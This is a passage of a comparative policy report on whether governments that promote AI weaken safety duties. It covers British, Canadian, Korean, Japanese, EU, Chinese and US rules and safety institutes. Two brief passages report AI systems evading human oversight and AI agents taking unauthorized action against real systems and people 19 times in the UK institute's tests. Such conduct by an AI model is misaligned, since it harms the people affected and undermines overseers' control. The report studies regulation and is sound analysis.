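| Weak safeguards for releases that can't be undone | Power to withhold or withdraw |
| Poor liability and redress | None, since these apply after harm |

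Most irreversible releases are of open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. A regulator can't recall a model once people have copies, so any check has to happen before release.

The original testing duty would have filled the second gap and helped with the third and fifth, but it would not have given anyone the power to act on a bad result. If the institute had found in 2025 that a model could help design a weapon, the developer could still have released it unless the law also gave someone the power to stop the release.

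The committee made much of its case on economic grounds. Citing OECD estimates, it reported that AI could add up to £38 billion a year to economic output, but argued that people won't use AI widely unless they trust it. It also thought Britain could export its skill in checking AI systems. The committee scrutinises the business department, so its members hear a great deal about growth, and they still wanted binding duties. They used the promotion of AI as an argument for safety, although they don't have to meet a target for data centres.

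The committee also wanted a statutory regulator separate from the institute. It credited the institute's success to voluntary cooperation and access to talent, and wanted to protect both. A company may be more willing to show a flaw to a scientist than to someone who could fine it. The Tony Blair Institute's *Getting the UK's Legislative Strategy for AI Right* similarly recommends an independent institute that does technical work and does not regulate. ControlAI instead wanted to turn the institute into the regulator. Its plan would have avoided building a second team of experts but left the new regulator under the technology department, which was also promoting AI at the time.

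The Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026) had examined the problem two months earlier, focusing on discrimination, privacy and redress. That committee wanted a new oversight body covering the whole AI supply chain (Woollacott, 2026, *Human rights committee calls for new AI safety law*). Two parliamentary committees with different concerns had therefore both concluded that existing oversight was inadequate. Britain has separated a safety regulator from an industry's promoters before, in North Sea oil.

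Members of the business committee soon relied on voluntary cooperation themselves. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI, had studied how far AI was speeding up research at Anthropic, and the company had removed some details from the published report. The committee's chair, Liam Byrne, asked about the redactions. White, the company's head of UK and Ireland, replied in a letter of 4 December, *METR’s Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic* (White, 2026), declining to supply the full version because it contained commercially sensitive information. White accepted that this "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work".

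### A power inside the cyber bill

The government had meanwhile begun to legislate more narrowly. On 12 October, the day Narayan confirmed the institute's access, ministers said they would explore AI measures through the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, already before Parliament. According to the Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026), they wanted to protect services such as hospitals and utilities, including from AI systems that evade human oversight. They would also look at how organisations could report serious incidents and near misses.

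The government tabled an amendment on 19 October. Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats* describes it as a way to understand how AI security incidents happen and stop them from recurring, with detailed regulations and a consultation with industry to follow. Smith (2026), in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, reads the clause more dramatically, as giving ministers very broad discretion to inspect AI companies and test their systems, wherever in the world the companies are.

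If Smith is right, something close to the testing power promised in 2024 had returned as part of a cybersecurity law. The 2024 plan would have placed a duty on developers, whereas the clause would let ministers create duties later. They could use it to demand a frontier model, or only to collect reports from hospitals after an attack, so a company can't tell from the clause what it will have to do. The clause therefore shows that ministers were willing to have stronger powers, but not that they were willing to use them on developers.

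The Commons considered the Lords' amendments to the bill on 24 November, according to Business Quarter's *Cyber notification rules raise communications challenges* (2026), and the bill was still going through Parliament on 28 November.

Ministers had already shown they would legislate on some AI products. According to Westminster Brief, a minister told MPs in May that existing rules covered AI at the point of use, and that the Crime and Policing Act 2026 gave the government powers over previously unregulated chatbots. As in India, the government found it easier to act on products the public uses than on pre-release model testing.

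### The argument from access

On 30 November Burnham called for countries to agree that humans must always keep control of AI (Prime Minister's Office, *We need to draw a line in the sand*, 2026). Six days later Reynolds, who was business secretary again, rejected a national law to achieve this. He told the BBC that it would be a problem if Britain took a legal step and "lost access to the frontier models". He thought a legal duty to test models independently before release would be counter-productive. Corbett (2026) reported in *UK cannot pass a law to make AI risks go away* that Reynolds also said it was "not as easy" as passing a law to make the risks go away. According to Constantin, officials also feared that the institute could lose its early access to American tools if Britain created a new regulator.

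The fear that British businesses could lose the chance to buy new models is about promoting AI. Safety is part of the reason for also protecting the institute's access to models before they go on sale, since a law that ended early testing could leave Britain knowing less about the dangers than it does now.

The September episode both supports and weakens Reynolds's argument. It showed that Britain can lose access to models and that the decision may be made in Washington. But Britain lost access to Mythos 5.1 with no testing law in place, so avoiding legislation doesn't guarantee continued access. Byrne replied that Parliament can still set the terms for AI sold in Britain. Most developers presumably want British customers, and a company that refused a test would have to give them up. However, Britain is a smaller market than the EU, and developers might delay a British release with little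 loss.

Ministers seem to be giving up a testing duty to avoid driving away major developers, though nobody has shown that any would leave Britain over it. Anthropic told Byrne's committee that it valued its work with the institute, and pointed to its chief executive's proposals for AI safety legislation. But Anthropic's refusal to hand over the unredacted report suggests that a company can support regulation in general and still resist a particular British inspector.

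### Promotion or dependence

Internal capture and dependence on foreign developers both predict that the UK would have no testing duty, but they differ on when the duty should return. If the ministry promoting AI was holding it back, the duty should have become more likely when the institute left that ministry and a prime minister with other priorities took over. If dependence was the obstacle, the reorganisation should have made little difference, and UK policy should have followed changes in Washington.

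The record since July 2026 fits dependence somewhat better than internal capture. The institute moved, Starmer left, and ministers still rejected the duty. Their main legislative step came on 12 October, when they said they would look at incident reporting. Three days earlier, President Trump's AI task force had changed American policy by saying that developers must report security incidents. The timing could be a coincidence, because reports of AI agents attacking government websites and warnings from former employees of AI companies appeared in the same weeks. The reorganisation is also a poor test of internal capture, since AI strategy moved to the Cabinet Office with the institute.

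Earlier events offer better support for internal capture. If The Guardian's account is right, ministers held back the bill in 2025 partly to keep Britain attractive to AI companies, so a promotion goal inside government weakened a planned safety duty. If the companies asked for the delay, it might also have been ordinary regulatory capture. The government has not published a draft of the bill, so outsiders can't tell whether it narrowed the testing duty before dropping it, or who objected to the duty.

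The two explanations overlap because Britain's promotion mission depends on the companies that the testing duty would cover. When Trump visited in September 2025, the two governments signed a technology agreement and American companies announced £31 billion of investment in Britain, much of it in data centres. A minister who wants those data centres has more to lose from a quarrel with Washington than one who only wants to buy the software. Dependence may explain why Britain fears the consequences of a testing duty, but the government's own growth policy has increased the investment it could lose by imposing one.

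## Canada, South Korea and Japan: AI laws from departments that promote AI

Britain never published its AI bill, but Canada, South Korea and Japan all published theirs in full. In each of these three countries, the drafters worked in a part of government that also promotes AI. The three bills differ greatly in strength.

| | Canada | South Korea | Japan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Law | Artificial Intelligence and Data Act, proposed in 2022 | AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026 | AI Promotion Act of 2025 |
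| Drafted by | The industry department | The science and technology ministry | The Cabinet Office |
| Highest step on the obligation scale | Power to withhold or withdraw | Power to withhold or withdraw | Voluntary principles |
| Largest fine for breaking the main duties | C$10 million or 3% of global revenue, whichever is more | 30 million won (about US$20,000) | None |
| What happened | Died in Parliament in January 2025 | In force, with fines and most investigations on hold for at least a year | In force |

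### Canada's bill and its commissioner

Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada (ISED), the federal industry department, wrote Canada's proposed Artificial Intelligence and Data Act. ISED's mandate includes making Canadian industry more productive and competitive. The government introduced the act in June 2022 as part of Bill C-27, which would also have rewritten privacy law. The bill's preamble called trust in the digital economy "key to ensuring its growth", so its drafters presented safety partly as a way to promote the industry.

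Most of the duties concerned "high-impact" AI systems, a term the government was to define later in regulations. A company responsible for such a system would have had to identify and reduce the risks of harm and biased results, monitor its safeguards and publish a plain-language description of the system. It would also have had to tell the minister if the system caused serious harm or was likely to. The minister could have demanded an audit, or ordered the company to stop using a system that posed a serious risk of imminent harm. An industry department proposed these powers, which are stronger than those India or Britain has adopted over AI developers.

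Enforcement was the weak point because the industry minister would have appointed the AI and Data Commissioner and decided which powers the commissioner could use. Brandusescu and Sieber (2025) argue in *Missed opportunities in AI regulation* that this would have made independent oversight depend on the minister's discretion. If the commissioner had found a dangerous fault in a product that ISED had helped to fund, the minister responsible for that funding could have limited the response.

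In 2023, ISED responded that writing the commissioner's role into law would separate it from the department's other work. It also argued that policymakers and enforcers needed to work closely together while the rules were new. That argument has some merit, because enforcement would have taught officials which rules worked. But a separate title would have done little to change the commissioner's incentives if the minister still controlled the commissioner's appointment and powers.

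### What witnesses told Parliament

In late 2023 Brandusescu told Canada's House of Commons Standing Committee on Industry and Technology that ISED could not be trusted to both promote and regulate AI without independent oversight. She cited nuclear regulators as a precedent and wanted several departments to redraft the bill together.

Not all the other witnesses thought a more independent regulator would solve the problem. Bianca Wylie, who works on digital governance, wanted Parliament to remove the AI part of the bill and let the ministers for health, transport and other fields deal with AI in their own areas. When an MP asked about a commissioner modelled on Canada's independent privacy commissioner, Wylie rejected any AI commissioner. Ashley Casovan, who had led the writing of the government's rules for its own automated decisions, supported AI legislation and suggested regular audits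 of companies, so that the commissioner wouldn't have to wait for a problem before ordering one.

Witnesses also criticised the consultation. Brandusescu and Sieber report that ISED did not consult on the AI part of the bill before introducing it. Afterwards it held more than 300 invitation-only meetings, nine of them with civil society. At the hearing, an MP who had seen the minister's list counted 216 meetings that were "basically with big business" and 28 with academics. By those counts, businesses had roughly 70% of the meetings and civil society about 3%.

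The numbers suggest that officials heard far more about what the duties would cost companies than about the harm AI might do to other people, though they can't show what anyone asked for or whether ISED agreed. An industry department probably has more business contacts than, say, a human rights commission, so this imbalance could be unintentional.

### Weaker duties or less trust

After many meetings with business, the minister proposed amendments in late 2023 that listed types of high-impact system and added duties for general-purpose models, making the bill more specific and in some ways broader. If ISED's promotion role had weakened the bill, its duties would probably have shrunk. The bill never took effect, so there is no way to check whether ISED would have enforced it weakly.

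There is better evidence that the dual role reduced trust in the bill. Critics doubted ISED's motives as well as its drafting, and their objections helped to slow the bill. One MP complained of receiving large packages of amendments midway through the committee's work and was reluctant to give the department more power. The bill died, along with all other unfinished bills, when the government prorogued Parliament on 6 January 2025.

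Brandusescu and Sieber blame the bill's failure on delays caused by its flaws. That is plausible, but the AI rules were also tied to a long privacy bill, and prorogation ended bills unrelated to AI too. Brandusescu and Sieber also argue that departments with both roles "inevitably" favour promotion. One bill that never became law can't establish this, so the claim rests mostly on the nuclear precedent and on interviews about industry influence.

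Later events are stronger evidence that promoting AI affected the duties Canada imposed. After the April 2025 election, Prime Minister Mark Carney appointed Evan Solomon as Canada's first AI minister. That June, Solomon said Canada would move away from "over-indexing on warnings and regulation" and concentrate on the economic benefits of AI. He did not plan to bring the old bill back in full. By the end of 2025 the government had introduced no replacement, and its main instrument for advanced generative AI was a voluntary code that ISED had issued in 2023. ISED had also set up an AI safety institute in November 2024, but it couldn't impose duties.

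Canada had thus moved from proposing a power to stop dangerous systems to relying on voluntary principles, and the minister responsible openly cited growth as a reason. American policy may have contributed, since the US government had turned against AI regulation and was in a trade dispute with Canada.

### Why a Korean ministry wanted binding duties

South Korea's law borrowed the term "high-impact AI" from the Canadian bill, according to *Emulating Brussels but Recalibrating in Seoul* (Park, 2026). Park, a law professor, advised the ministry against copying the EU's approach and later worked on reforming the Act through a presidential council. He therefore has inside knowledge, but he is not neutral. He discloses that the ministry he criticises helped to fund his research.

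South Korea's Ministry of Science and ICT (information and communications technology) both promotes AI and enforces the AI Basic Act. In August 2025 it chose five teams to build national AI models with state-supplied chips and data. One was LG AI Research, which the minister, Bae Kyung-hoon, had led before joining the government. The ministry is also developing a project called "AI for Everyone". Bae has predicted that every citizen will have an AI agent (quoted in 박, 2026, *배경훈 부총리 “모두의 AI로 'AI 강국' 실현”…토큰·수익 환원 제안*).

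Park gives several reasons why the ministry chose binding duties despite these interests. Its AI policy team came from the side of the ministry that regulates telecoms, which had already extended its authority to internet platforms. A general AI law gave the ministry authority over a technology that other agencies also wanted to regulate. The Korean public tends to blame the government for accidents that no law covered. These rewards for regulating could lead a promoter to write more rules than it otherwise would, and the multitask model leaves them out.

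The ministry also needed votes. Park describes the bill as a bargain that combined help for the industry with safety duties. Officials hinted to him that they mainly wanted a legal basis for promoting AI, and that they had to include the duties to win over activist groups and progressive lawmakers.

One example of this bargaining is a clause the ministry wanted in the law, stating the principle of "allow first, regulate later". Activist groups objected, and in 2023 the National Human Rights Commission recommended deleting it. The dispute helped stall the bill, which lapsed when the parliamentary term ended in 2024. In the next term, lawmakers removed the clause and passed the Act that December by 260 votes to 1, with three abstentions.

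In South Korea, the ministry that promotes AI tried to limit future safety rules, and people outside the ministry stopped it. Korea's binding duties therefore show that such a ministry can impose them, but they are weaker evidence that it would do so without outside pressure.

### What the AI Basic Act requires

The Act's strictest model duties apply to systems that were trained with at least 10²⁶ computing operations, use cutting-edge technology, and could broadly and seriously affect people's lives, safety or basic rights. Ten thousand chips, each performing 400 trillion operations a second, would need more than nine months to perform 10²⁶ operations. The developer of such a system must assess and reduce risks throughout the system's life, set up a way to monitor and respond to accidents, and send the results to the minister.

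Park reports that no Korean model had reached the computing threshold of 10²⁶ by early 2026. He cites estimates that two American models, Grok 4 and GPT-4.5, used roughly four to five times that much. The duty therefore did not apply to the models that the ministry was funding. A lower threshold was possible, since the EU presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risks at a tenth of the Korean threshold. However, the Korean clause drew partly on a Californian bill that also used 10²⁶, which suggests that the ministry didn't choose the number just to protect its own teams.

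A broader set of duties covers high-impact systems used in areas such as hiring, lending, medical devices and nuclear plants. Providers must manage risks, explain results as far as is technically feasible, arrange human oversight and keep records. They are supposed to "endeavor" to assess effects on basic rights, but face no penalty if they don't. The Act also encourages these assessments through government purchasing, by directing public bodies to give priority to products that have had one.

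Companies must also tell users when a service relies on generative or high-impact AI and must label AI-generated material. Deepfakes need labels that people can clearly recognise.

The ministry can order a company to suspend a service that threatens safety, according to Cooley (2026). The maximum fine is only 30 million won. Asia News Network's *South Korea sets AI safety rules, first in world* reports that companies are fined only if they ignore an order. But two law firms, Cooley and Shin & Kim (*AI Basic Act Update*, 2026), list some breaches that can lead directly to a fine, such as failing to tell users about AI.

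Foreign companies with at least 1 trillion won in annual revenue must appoint a representative in Korea. For a company of exactly that size, the largest fine would be 0.003% of a year's revenue. Canada's bill would have allowed a fine of 3%. Korea's fine alone would hardly deter a large developer, although a suspension order could.

### Whether delay and small fines show promotion at work

The ministry announced that it would wait at least a year before imposing fines and would investigate only exceptional cases during that time, such as those involving deaths or human rights violations. There seems to be no public record of a fine or suspension order under the Act so far, which is unsurprising because the grace period runs until at least January 2027.

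The delay is weaker evidence that the government was promoting AI than it looks, because companies needed time to read the rules. The government issued the detailed decree one day before the law took effect and the guidelines on the day itself. Companies were still confused months later. 조 (2026), in *AI기본법 곳곳 '해석 공백'…워터마크·고영향AI 혼선 여전*, reports that the ministry's help desk had received 461 online queries by September, including 212 about transparency and 117 about what counted as high-impact AI.

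In April 2025 a lawmaker proposed postponing the rules for three years, the longest delay on offer, but the bill failed to win support in committee. The ministry denied reports that it had decided on such a delay. If it had wanted only to spare the industry, it could have backed the bill.

The small fines are stronger evidence that the ministry's promotion mission shaped the Act. When the Act took effect, the ministry said the law focused on promoting industry and kept obligations and sanctions to a minimum. Korea is stricter with technology companies on privacy, where a separate commission enforces the law and penalties can reach 3% of revenue. But the privacy law is much older, and lawmakers raised its penalties only after years of data leaks, so they might later raise the penalties for AI too.

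### Who the guidelines protect

The clearest softening happened in the ministry's guidelines. Park gives the example of a developer that makes a hiring system, a start-up that resells it, a company that uses it to choose staff, and a person who applies for a job there. Under the EU's law, the developer and the hiring company both have duties that protect the applicant. Under the Korean guidelines, the hiring company is merely a "user". The developer and the reseller have the duties, and they must mainly protect the hiring company, which is their customer.

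Part of the problem was in the Act, which mostly refers to protecting "users" and rarely mentions other people whom AI affects. But Park thinks that lawmakers meant companies like the hiring firm to have duties, and that the ministry excluded them because it worried about burdening so many industries. The guidelines also narrowed the definition of high-impact AI, largely leaving out systems in which a person makes the final decision. The ministry said in January that few systems apart from highly automated cars currently met the definition.

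This comes close to showing that promotion weakened a duty. Lawmakers passed a text, and the ministry that promotes AI interpreted it narrowly, citing the burden on business. But a trade group representing Microsoft, OpenAI and other American companies had also asked for changes to the draft rules, and Park says the government took such views seriously because of the alliance with Washington and the risk of trade disputes. Ordinary lobbying, foreign pressure and internal capture could all have contributed.

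The ministry made its biggest concessions on the duties that would have reached the most Korean businesses. Park found that it left the duties on the most powerful models, which no Korean developer had to meet at the time, largely as lawmakers intended. It made the labelling rules stricter in one respect, after the chair of the parliamentary committee told it to require at least one visible or audible notice alongside hidden labels. A ministry trying to protect domestic industry would probably have made similar choices.

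Under the narrow reading, a bank that builds its own AI to assess loans could argue that it provides customers with a loan, not AI, and so needn't tell them that AI judged their application. *어디까지 고영향 AI인가…AI기본법 적용 현장서 혼선* (김, 2026) reports that the lawyer Kang Ji-won gave this example at a seminar in November 2026. Kang didn't say that this reading was correct, but wanted the law to rule it out. By contrast, *사내용 AI까지 규제?* (박, 2026) reports that the Federation of Korean Industries, a business group, asked for 19 changes to the rules and objected to regulating a company's internal AI in the same way as services for customers.

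### Promotional amendments moved first

The amendments to the Act that lawmakers have completed mostly promote AI. Since 21 July 2026, public bodies have had to consider AI products first when buying, according to 이데일리's *AI기본법 시행 반년…‘세계 두 번째’ 타이틀 뒤 남은 과제는* (2026). The same package included support for people who have difficulty using AI. In October another amendment passed, requiring training data from government projects to go to a shared AI data hub (이, 2026, *과기부, AI기본법 개정안 통과…데이터 연계·개방 의무화*).

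Several safety proposals were still pending in August. 안 (2026), in *고위험 AI 관리부터 생성물 표시 완화까지…올 1월 시행 'AI기본법' 개정안 10여건*, counted nine new amendment bills in about six weeks. One would let the state designate and manage models that endanger national security or public safety. Another would make companies set limits in advance on what their AI agents may do. But bills to relax labelling were also pending, and sharing data is less controversial than restricting models, so the order in which bills pass is only modest evidence of the government's priorities.

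The ministry has meanwhile asked academics, companies and civil society groups to help revise the Act. Its working group began drafting clauses in September and may write two versions of a clause where members sharply disagree (이, 2026, *AI기본법 연구반, 조문화 착수…제도개선 속도낸다*). If the ministry publishes both versions and then picks one, outsiders will be able to see what it rejected. They will also learn from whether the ministry ends the grace period in January 2027 or extends it.

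### Japan's law without penalties

Japan's Cabinet Office, which coordinates policy for the prime minister and runs the national science and innovation strategy, drafted the AI Promotion Act, and parliament passed it in May 2025. Its full title mentions promoting AI research, development and use, but not safety. Park describes the act as "soft law" that relies on guidance, cooperation and international norms.

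The Japanese government said it acted mainly because Japan was behind other countries in developing and using AI, and because many Japanese people were anxious about the technology. Officials thought that existing laws on crime, privacy and copyright already covered many harms, and that the state should add binding rules only where those laws and companies' own efforts fell short. Penalties might also have discouraged the companies whose investment the government wanted.

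Because the Act has no penalties, the state relies mostly on information and persuasion. It can study cases where AI has harmed people's rights, advise and guide companies, and publish its findings. Companies have a duty to cooperate with government policy but face no fine if they refuse. The Act therefore falls under voluntary principles on the obligation scale.

That placement may understate its influence. Japanese companies often follow official guidance, partly because they value their reputations and will need to deal with the same officials again. Guidance may work less well on a foreign developer that has few staff in Japan and doesn't want government contracts. The Act therefore seems weakest against the companies that build the most powerful models.

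The law also puts the same politicians in charge of promotion and safety. The prime minister leads an AI Strategic Headquarters, made up of the whole cabinet, that draws up the national AI plan. Japan's AI safety institute, set up in 2024, is part of an agency under the industry ministry. If the institute found a serious danger in a model, it could warn the government, but the law gives neither of them the power to stop the model's release.

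In February 2024 a working group in Japan's governing Liberal Democratic Party outlined a stricter law for developers of the most powerful models. The government would have designated these developers and required them to test their models for dangerous abilities and report on their safeguards, with penalties for breaking the rules. The Act passed fifteen months later included none of these duties.

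The change fits the idea that a government promoting AI prefers light duties. But the working group wrote one text and the Cabinet Office wrote the other, so no ministry was cutting its own draft. American policy also changed between the two texts, and European governments were becoming more worried about the cost of their own AI rules.

Korea's law also came from a ministry that promotes AI, so the drafter's role can't by itself explain why Korea has binding duties and Japan doesn't. One possible reason is that Korean officials needed the support of lawmakers and activist groups who cared about safety, and had already seen one bill stall without it. Japan's drafters appear to have faced less such pressure, and could pass a promotion law without adding penalties to win votes.

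## Comparisons across many countries

The history of one country can show how a safety duty survived or weakened there, but finding out whether governments with large promotion missions usually impose lighter duties requires comparing many countries. Most such comparisons so far rely on national AI strategies, the documents in which governments set out their plans for the technology.

### Sorting strategies by the state's role

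Papyshev and Yarime (2023) gathered 41 national strategies for *The state's role in governing artificial intelligence*. They dropped seven that they couldn't find in English and three that covered more than AI. The remaining 31 dated from 2017 to 2021, before ChatGPT was released.

They classified these strategies in two ways and averaged the results. For the first, they read each strategy and noted which of 13 functions the government planned to perform. They filed research, infrastructure, public-sector uses and national challenges under "development". Ethics, regulation, data and national security went under "control", and training, funding, help for companies, publicity and international cooperation under "promotion". Ireland's strategy included two development functions, two control functions and four promotion functions, so it scored 25%, 25% and 50%.

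Then they ran a topic model, a program that finds groups of words that tend to occur together and estimates how much of each document belongs to each group. The model produced three topics, which they gave the same three names.

| Group | What the state mainly does | Members include |
|---|---|---|
| Development | Chooses a direction and leads others towards it | China, Japan, South Korea, Russia |
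| Control | Protects the public from AI's risks | Many EU countries, Norway, Mexico, Uruguay |
| Promotion | Helps private companies to take the lead | UK, US, India, Saudi Arabia, Singapore, Ireland, Lithuania |

Some countries only just made it into their group. Lithuania averaged 37.5% for promotion and 34.5% for control.

The groups have not predicted later laws very well. The topic model assigned more than 70% of both the Japanese and the South Korean strategies to development, but South Korea later adopted binding duties, while Japan adopted a law without penalties. Ireland and Lithuania are in the promotion group, but the EU's AI Act applies to them as much as to Germany.

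The scores also can't be used to test whether promotion weakens safety duties, because the three percentages add up to 100. Suppose a strategy has two control functions and two promotion functions, so control scores 50%. If the government adds two more promotion functions without dropping any rules, control falls to 33%. Promotion would therefore appear to displace control even if the two had no effect on each other.

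### Newer datasets

*Policy Convergence and Divergence Across National and Within Regional AI Strategies* (Faveri and Bhasin, 2026) avoided this problem by recording whether each theme was present. Faveri and Bhasin looked for strategies in 205 countries, found them in 95, and coded 74 documents available in English, including updated versions. Of the 74, 71 supported AI research, 59 included the goal of becoming an AI leader, and fewer than 30 focused on legislation or regulation.

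Governments evidently find it easier to promise research than regulation. But a goal that nearly every government shares can't explain why some regulate and others don't. It would be more useful to know whether the 59 strategies that aim for leadership are less likely to plan legislation than the other 15, but Faveri and Bhasin's published results count each theme separately, so they don't show this.

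Strategies also set out promises rather than legal requirements. *Who Can Change Course?* (2026), a review of research on AI sovereignty, treats strategies as evidence of what institutions want to do, and notes that more evidence is needed on how they are implemented.

In *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions*, Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues (2026) coded 382 provisions on general-purpose AI from 101 laws, guidelines, strategies and bills in 19 countries and the EU. They left out the United States and China because those countries host the frontier developers. Only 85 provisions, or 22%, were binding. The EU had 26 of these and Brazil 18, while ten jurisdictions had none. Only the EU and South Korea had binding, economy-wide rules in force that required model developers to assess risks.

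Schwab and colleagues also noticed that some of the most demanding bills came from Kenya, Nigeria, Brazil and Chile, while countries with more developed AI industries often chose voluntary rules. They say they can't tell from their data whether bills become less demanding as the industry grows. None of the four bills had passed, and a government can easily propose a strict law. California is a counterexample. It is home to OpenAI and Anthropic, and in 2025 it required large frontier developers to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents. The same act provides for a public computing cluster, so it promotes AI as well as regulating it.

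Sun and Chen (2025), in *Destined for Balance?*, came closer to testing institutional design. They compared eight countries using fuzzy-set analysis, which scores how fully each country belongs to a category such as "high income" and looks for combinations of categories that go with an outcome. Rich countries with strong AI research tended to spread the work of governing AI among local governments and companies, while those with weaker research tended to centralise it. But centralised oversight can be strict or lax, and Sun and Chen measured it partly by counting national strategies and laws, so a vague strategy counted as much as a binding law.

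No published study seems to test whether safety duties are stricter or lighter where governments spend more on AI, or where separate bodies promote and regulate it. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) covers both AI legislation and public investment in AI, so it could supply some of the data for such a study.

### Why a simple correlation would mislead

Even with good data, researchers have few countries to compare. With 20 countries, a correlation has to exceed about 0.44 (where 1 is a perfect match) to pass the usual 5% test for chance, and with eight it has to exceed about 0.71. The sample will grow as more countries adopt AI strategies. Stanford HAI's *Policy and Governance* reports that emerging economies produced more than half of the strategies newly adopted in 2024. But many new strategies may come with no AI law to compare them with.

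Wealth is harder to account for, because rich countries can afford both more chips and more regulators. Suppose a rich country spends $10 billion on AI and would have adopted 30 safety duties, but its promotion mission cuts them to 20. A poor country spends $100 million and can manage only five duties. A comparison of the two would link higher spending with more duties, even though promotion cut the rich country's duties by a third. Something similar may happen within the United States. Brookings' *Why AI policy thrives in some states and fades in others* found that the states most active on AI policy tended to have strong public finances, young populations and Democratic control.

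A country's size can confound comparisons in the same way, because a government with a large market can support a big AI programme and also impose rules without much fear that developers will leave. The rules could also affect the spending, if a government spends more on AI to make up for the burden they create.

A dataset that counts only binding provisions would leave out guidance that companies follow anyway, as they often do in Japan. In the UAE, according to Schwab and colleagues, a bank that ignores the central bank's AI guidance risks its licence.

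A better design would follow the same countries for several years and check whether safety duties weakened after a government expanded its promotion mission, compared with countries that made no such change. This would remove the effect of lasting differences between countries, such as wealth. It would still have trouble accounting for events that affect both promotion and safety, such as a new American policy.

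### The European Union's combined office

The European Commission set up its AI Office in 2024. *Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes* (Araujo, Fort and Guest, 2024) describes it as both a regulator and the EU's equivalent of an AI safety institute. The office also promotes AI, with units for innovation and for research excellence alongside those for safety and compliance. The Commission's wider promotion mission includes InvestAI, a 2025 plan to mobilise €200 billion, including €20 billion for very large computing centres.

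This combined office enforces some of the world's strictest duties on AI model developers. Developers of the most powerful models must test them adversarially, assess and reduce systemic risks, and report serious incidents. The Office can request information, run its own evaluations, and require a developer to restrict or withdraw a model. Since August 2026, the Commission has also been able to fine these developers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

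An amending law called the Digital Omnibus postponed the EU's rules for high-risk AI systems, such as those used in hiring, to December 2027 and August 2028, as The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The Commission's reasons for proposing the change included competitiveness and late technical standards, which had left companies unsure how to comply. The European Parliament and national governments also had to agree to the change.

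The amendment postponed duties that fall on many European businesses but left in force the model duties, which fall largely on American developers. American pressure would more naturally have produced the opposite result. The amendment also strengthened central oversight by making some providers report incidents directly to the AI Office instead of to national authorities. Promotion may therefore have affected which companies got relief without weakening the whole law.

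The Office's capacity could limit what it achieves with these powers. It started with €46.5 million of set-up funding, and Schwab and colleagues cite an assessment that it has too few resources for its mandate. Comparing this sum with the €20 billion is a poor way to judge the Commission's priorities, because computing centres cost far more than inspectors.

### China's draft and final rules

China is a rare case in this field because it published both a draft rule and a final rule, and ministries that promote AI joined between the two. The Cyberspace Administration issued draft rules on generative AI by itself in April 2023. It issued the final version in July with six other bodies, including the state planning commission and the science and industry ministries, all of which promote AI.

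| Subject | April draft | July final version |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | Providers must guarantee that it is true, accurate, objective and diverse | Providers must take effective measures to improve these qualities |
| Security assessment before launch | All services for the public | Services able to sway public opinion or mobilise people |
| Prohibited output | Retrain the model within three months to stop it recurring | Correct the model, with no fixed deadline |
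| Fines | 10,000 to 100,000 yuan where no other law applies | No fines of its own, though officials can suspend a service |
| Research and internal use | No explicit exemption | Exempt if the public can't use the service |

The final version also added passages encouraging innovation and the sharing of computing power. This is close to what we would expect to see if promotion had weakened a safety duty. But companies had also commented on the draft, and no public record shows who asked for each change. Some of the original duties were also unworkable, since nobody can guarantee that billions of sentences are true. The evidence therefore supports the view that promotion helped soften the rules, but it does not show how much of that influence came from ministries and how much from industry.

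In *The Promise and Perils of China's Regulation of Artificial Intelligence*, the legal scholar Angela Zhang argues that lenient enforcement is likely because the Chinese state makes AI policy, invests in AI companies, supplies them with resources and buys their products. A regulator who punishes a developer may therefore damage the state's own plans. Zhang thinks the rules give the public little protection and mainly signal support for growth. In her view, this approach could help Chinese companies for a while but make accidents more likely, because the state would be slow to respond to dangers.

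Her argument fits product safety better than political speech. Under requirements that took effect in 2024, Chinese developers must check at least 4,000 randomly chosen items of training data and find at least 96% of them free of illegal or unhealthy material, according to CADE's *Overview of AI policy in 15 jurisdictions*. The 31 risk categories include content that undermines "socialist core values". China, like India, has combined leniency towards developers with strict content duties. That leniency is also not permanent. Beijing encouraged its internet platforms for years before cracking down on them in 2020.

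### A change of course in Washington

At the start of 2026, the United States had a strong policy of promoting AI. After revoking the previous administration's safety order, the White House published an AI Action Plan in July 2025 that called for faster permits for data centres, fewer regulations and more exports of American AI. In the plan, the White House also asked the Commerce Department to evaluate frontier models for national security risks.

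In 2026 Washington added restraints without retreating from that policy. By July, as India's IT secretary noted, it was regulating access to certain frontier models. The White House then asked to test new models before Britain's institute did, and the task force demanded reports of security incidents.

A government determined to lead in AI thus tightened its demands on its own leading companies. A promotion mission evidently doesn't prevent stricter demands when a model threatens the state's own systems. Testing the best models at home first could also serve American leadership. These measures are weaker evidence of how such a mission affects obligations to prevent harms to the public, such as those from an unfair hiring system.

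The White House request and the task force's demand also came from the executive branch, not from an act of Congress. A president can make or drop such demands quickly, as the brief restriction on British testing showed.

### Where safety institutes sit

Governments often place their AI safety institutes under government bodies that also promote AI. The American institute is part of the Commerce Department, which renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in June 2025. Canada's and Japan's are under industry departments, and India's is part of the IndiaAI Mission.

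Araujo and colleagues reported that the first three institutes, in Britain, the United States and Japan, had close and productive relationships with companies, but that critics worried about the institutes' impartiality. Schwab and colleagues found evaluation bodies in eleven jurisdictions by July 2026, but only the EU's had the power to act on its findings.

An institute's place in government matters more when it has no powers, because it depends on someone else to act on its warnings. If that person is a minister whose job is to attract data centres, they have to weigh the warnings against their own targets. But being close to the minister can also help, because the minister may take advice from a trusted colleague more seriously than from an outside critic.

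Such institutes can still publish uncomfortable results. In July 2026, Britain's institute disclosed that AI agents had taken unauthorized action against real systems and people 19 times during its tests. A right to publish may protect an institute's independence better than moving it to another ministry, at least while the institute has no power to order changes.

### Ten governments compared

The table is current as of December 2026. The last column shows the highest step of AI-specific duties in force, and separates model duties from content duties where they differ greatly. "State ownership" refers to leading AI developers unless the table says otherwise.

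| Jurisdiction | Main promoter | Main rule-maker | State ownership | Step on the obligation scale |
|---|---|---|---|---|
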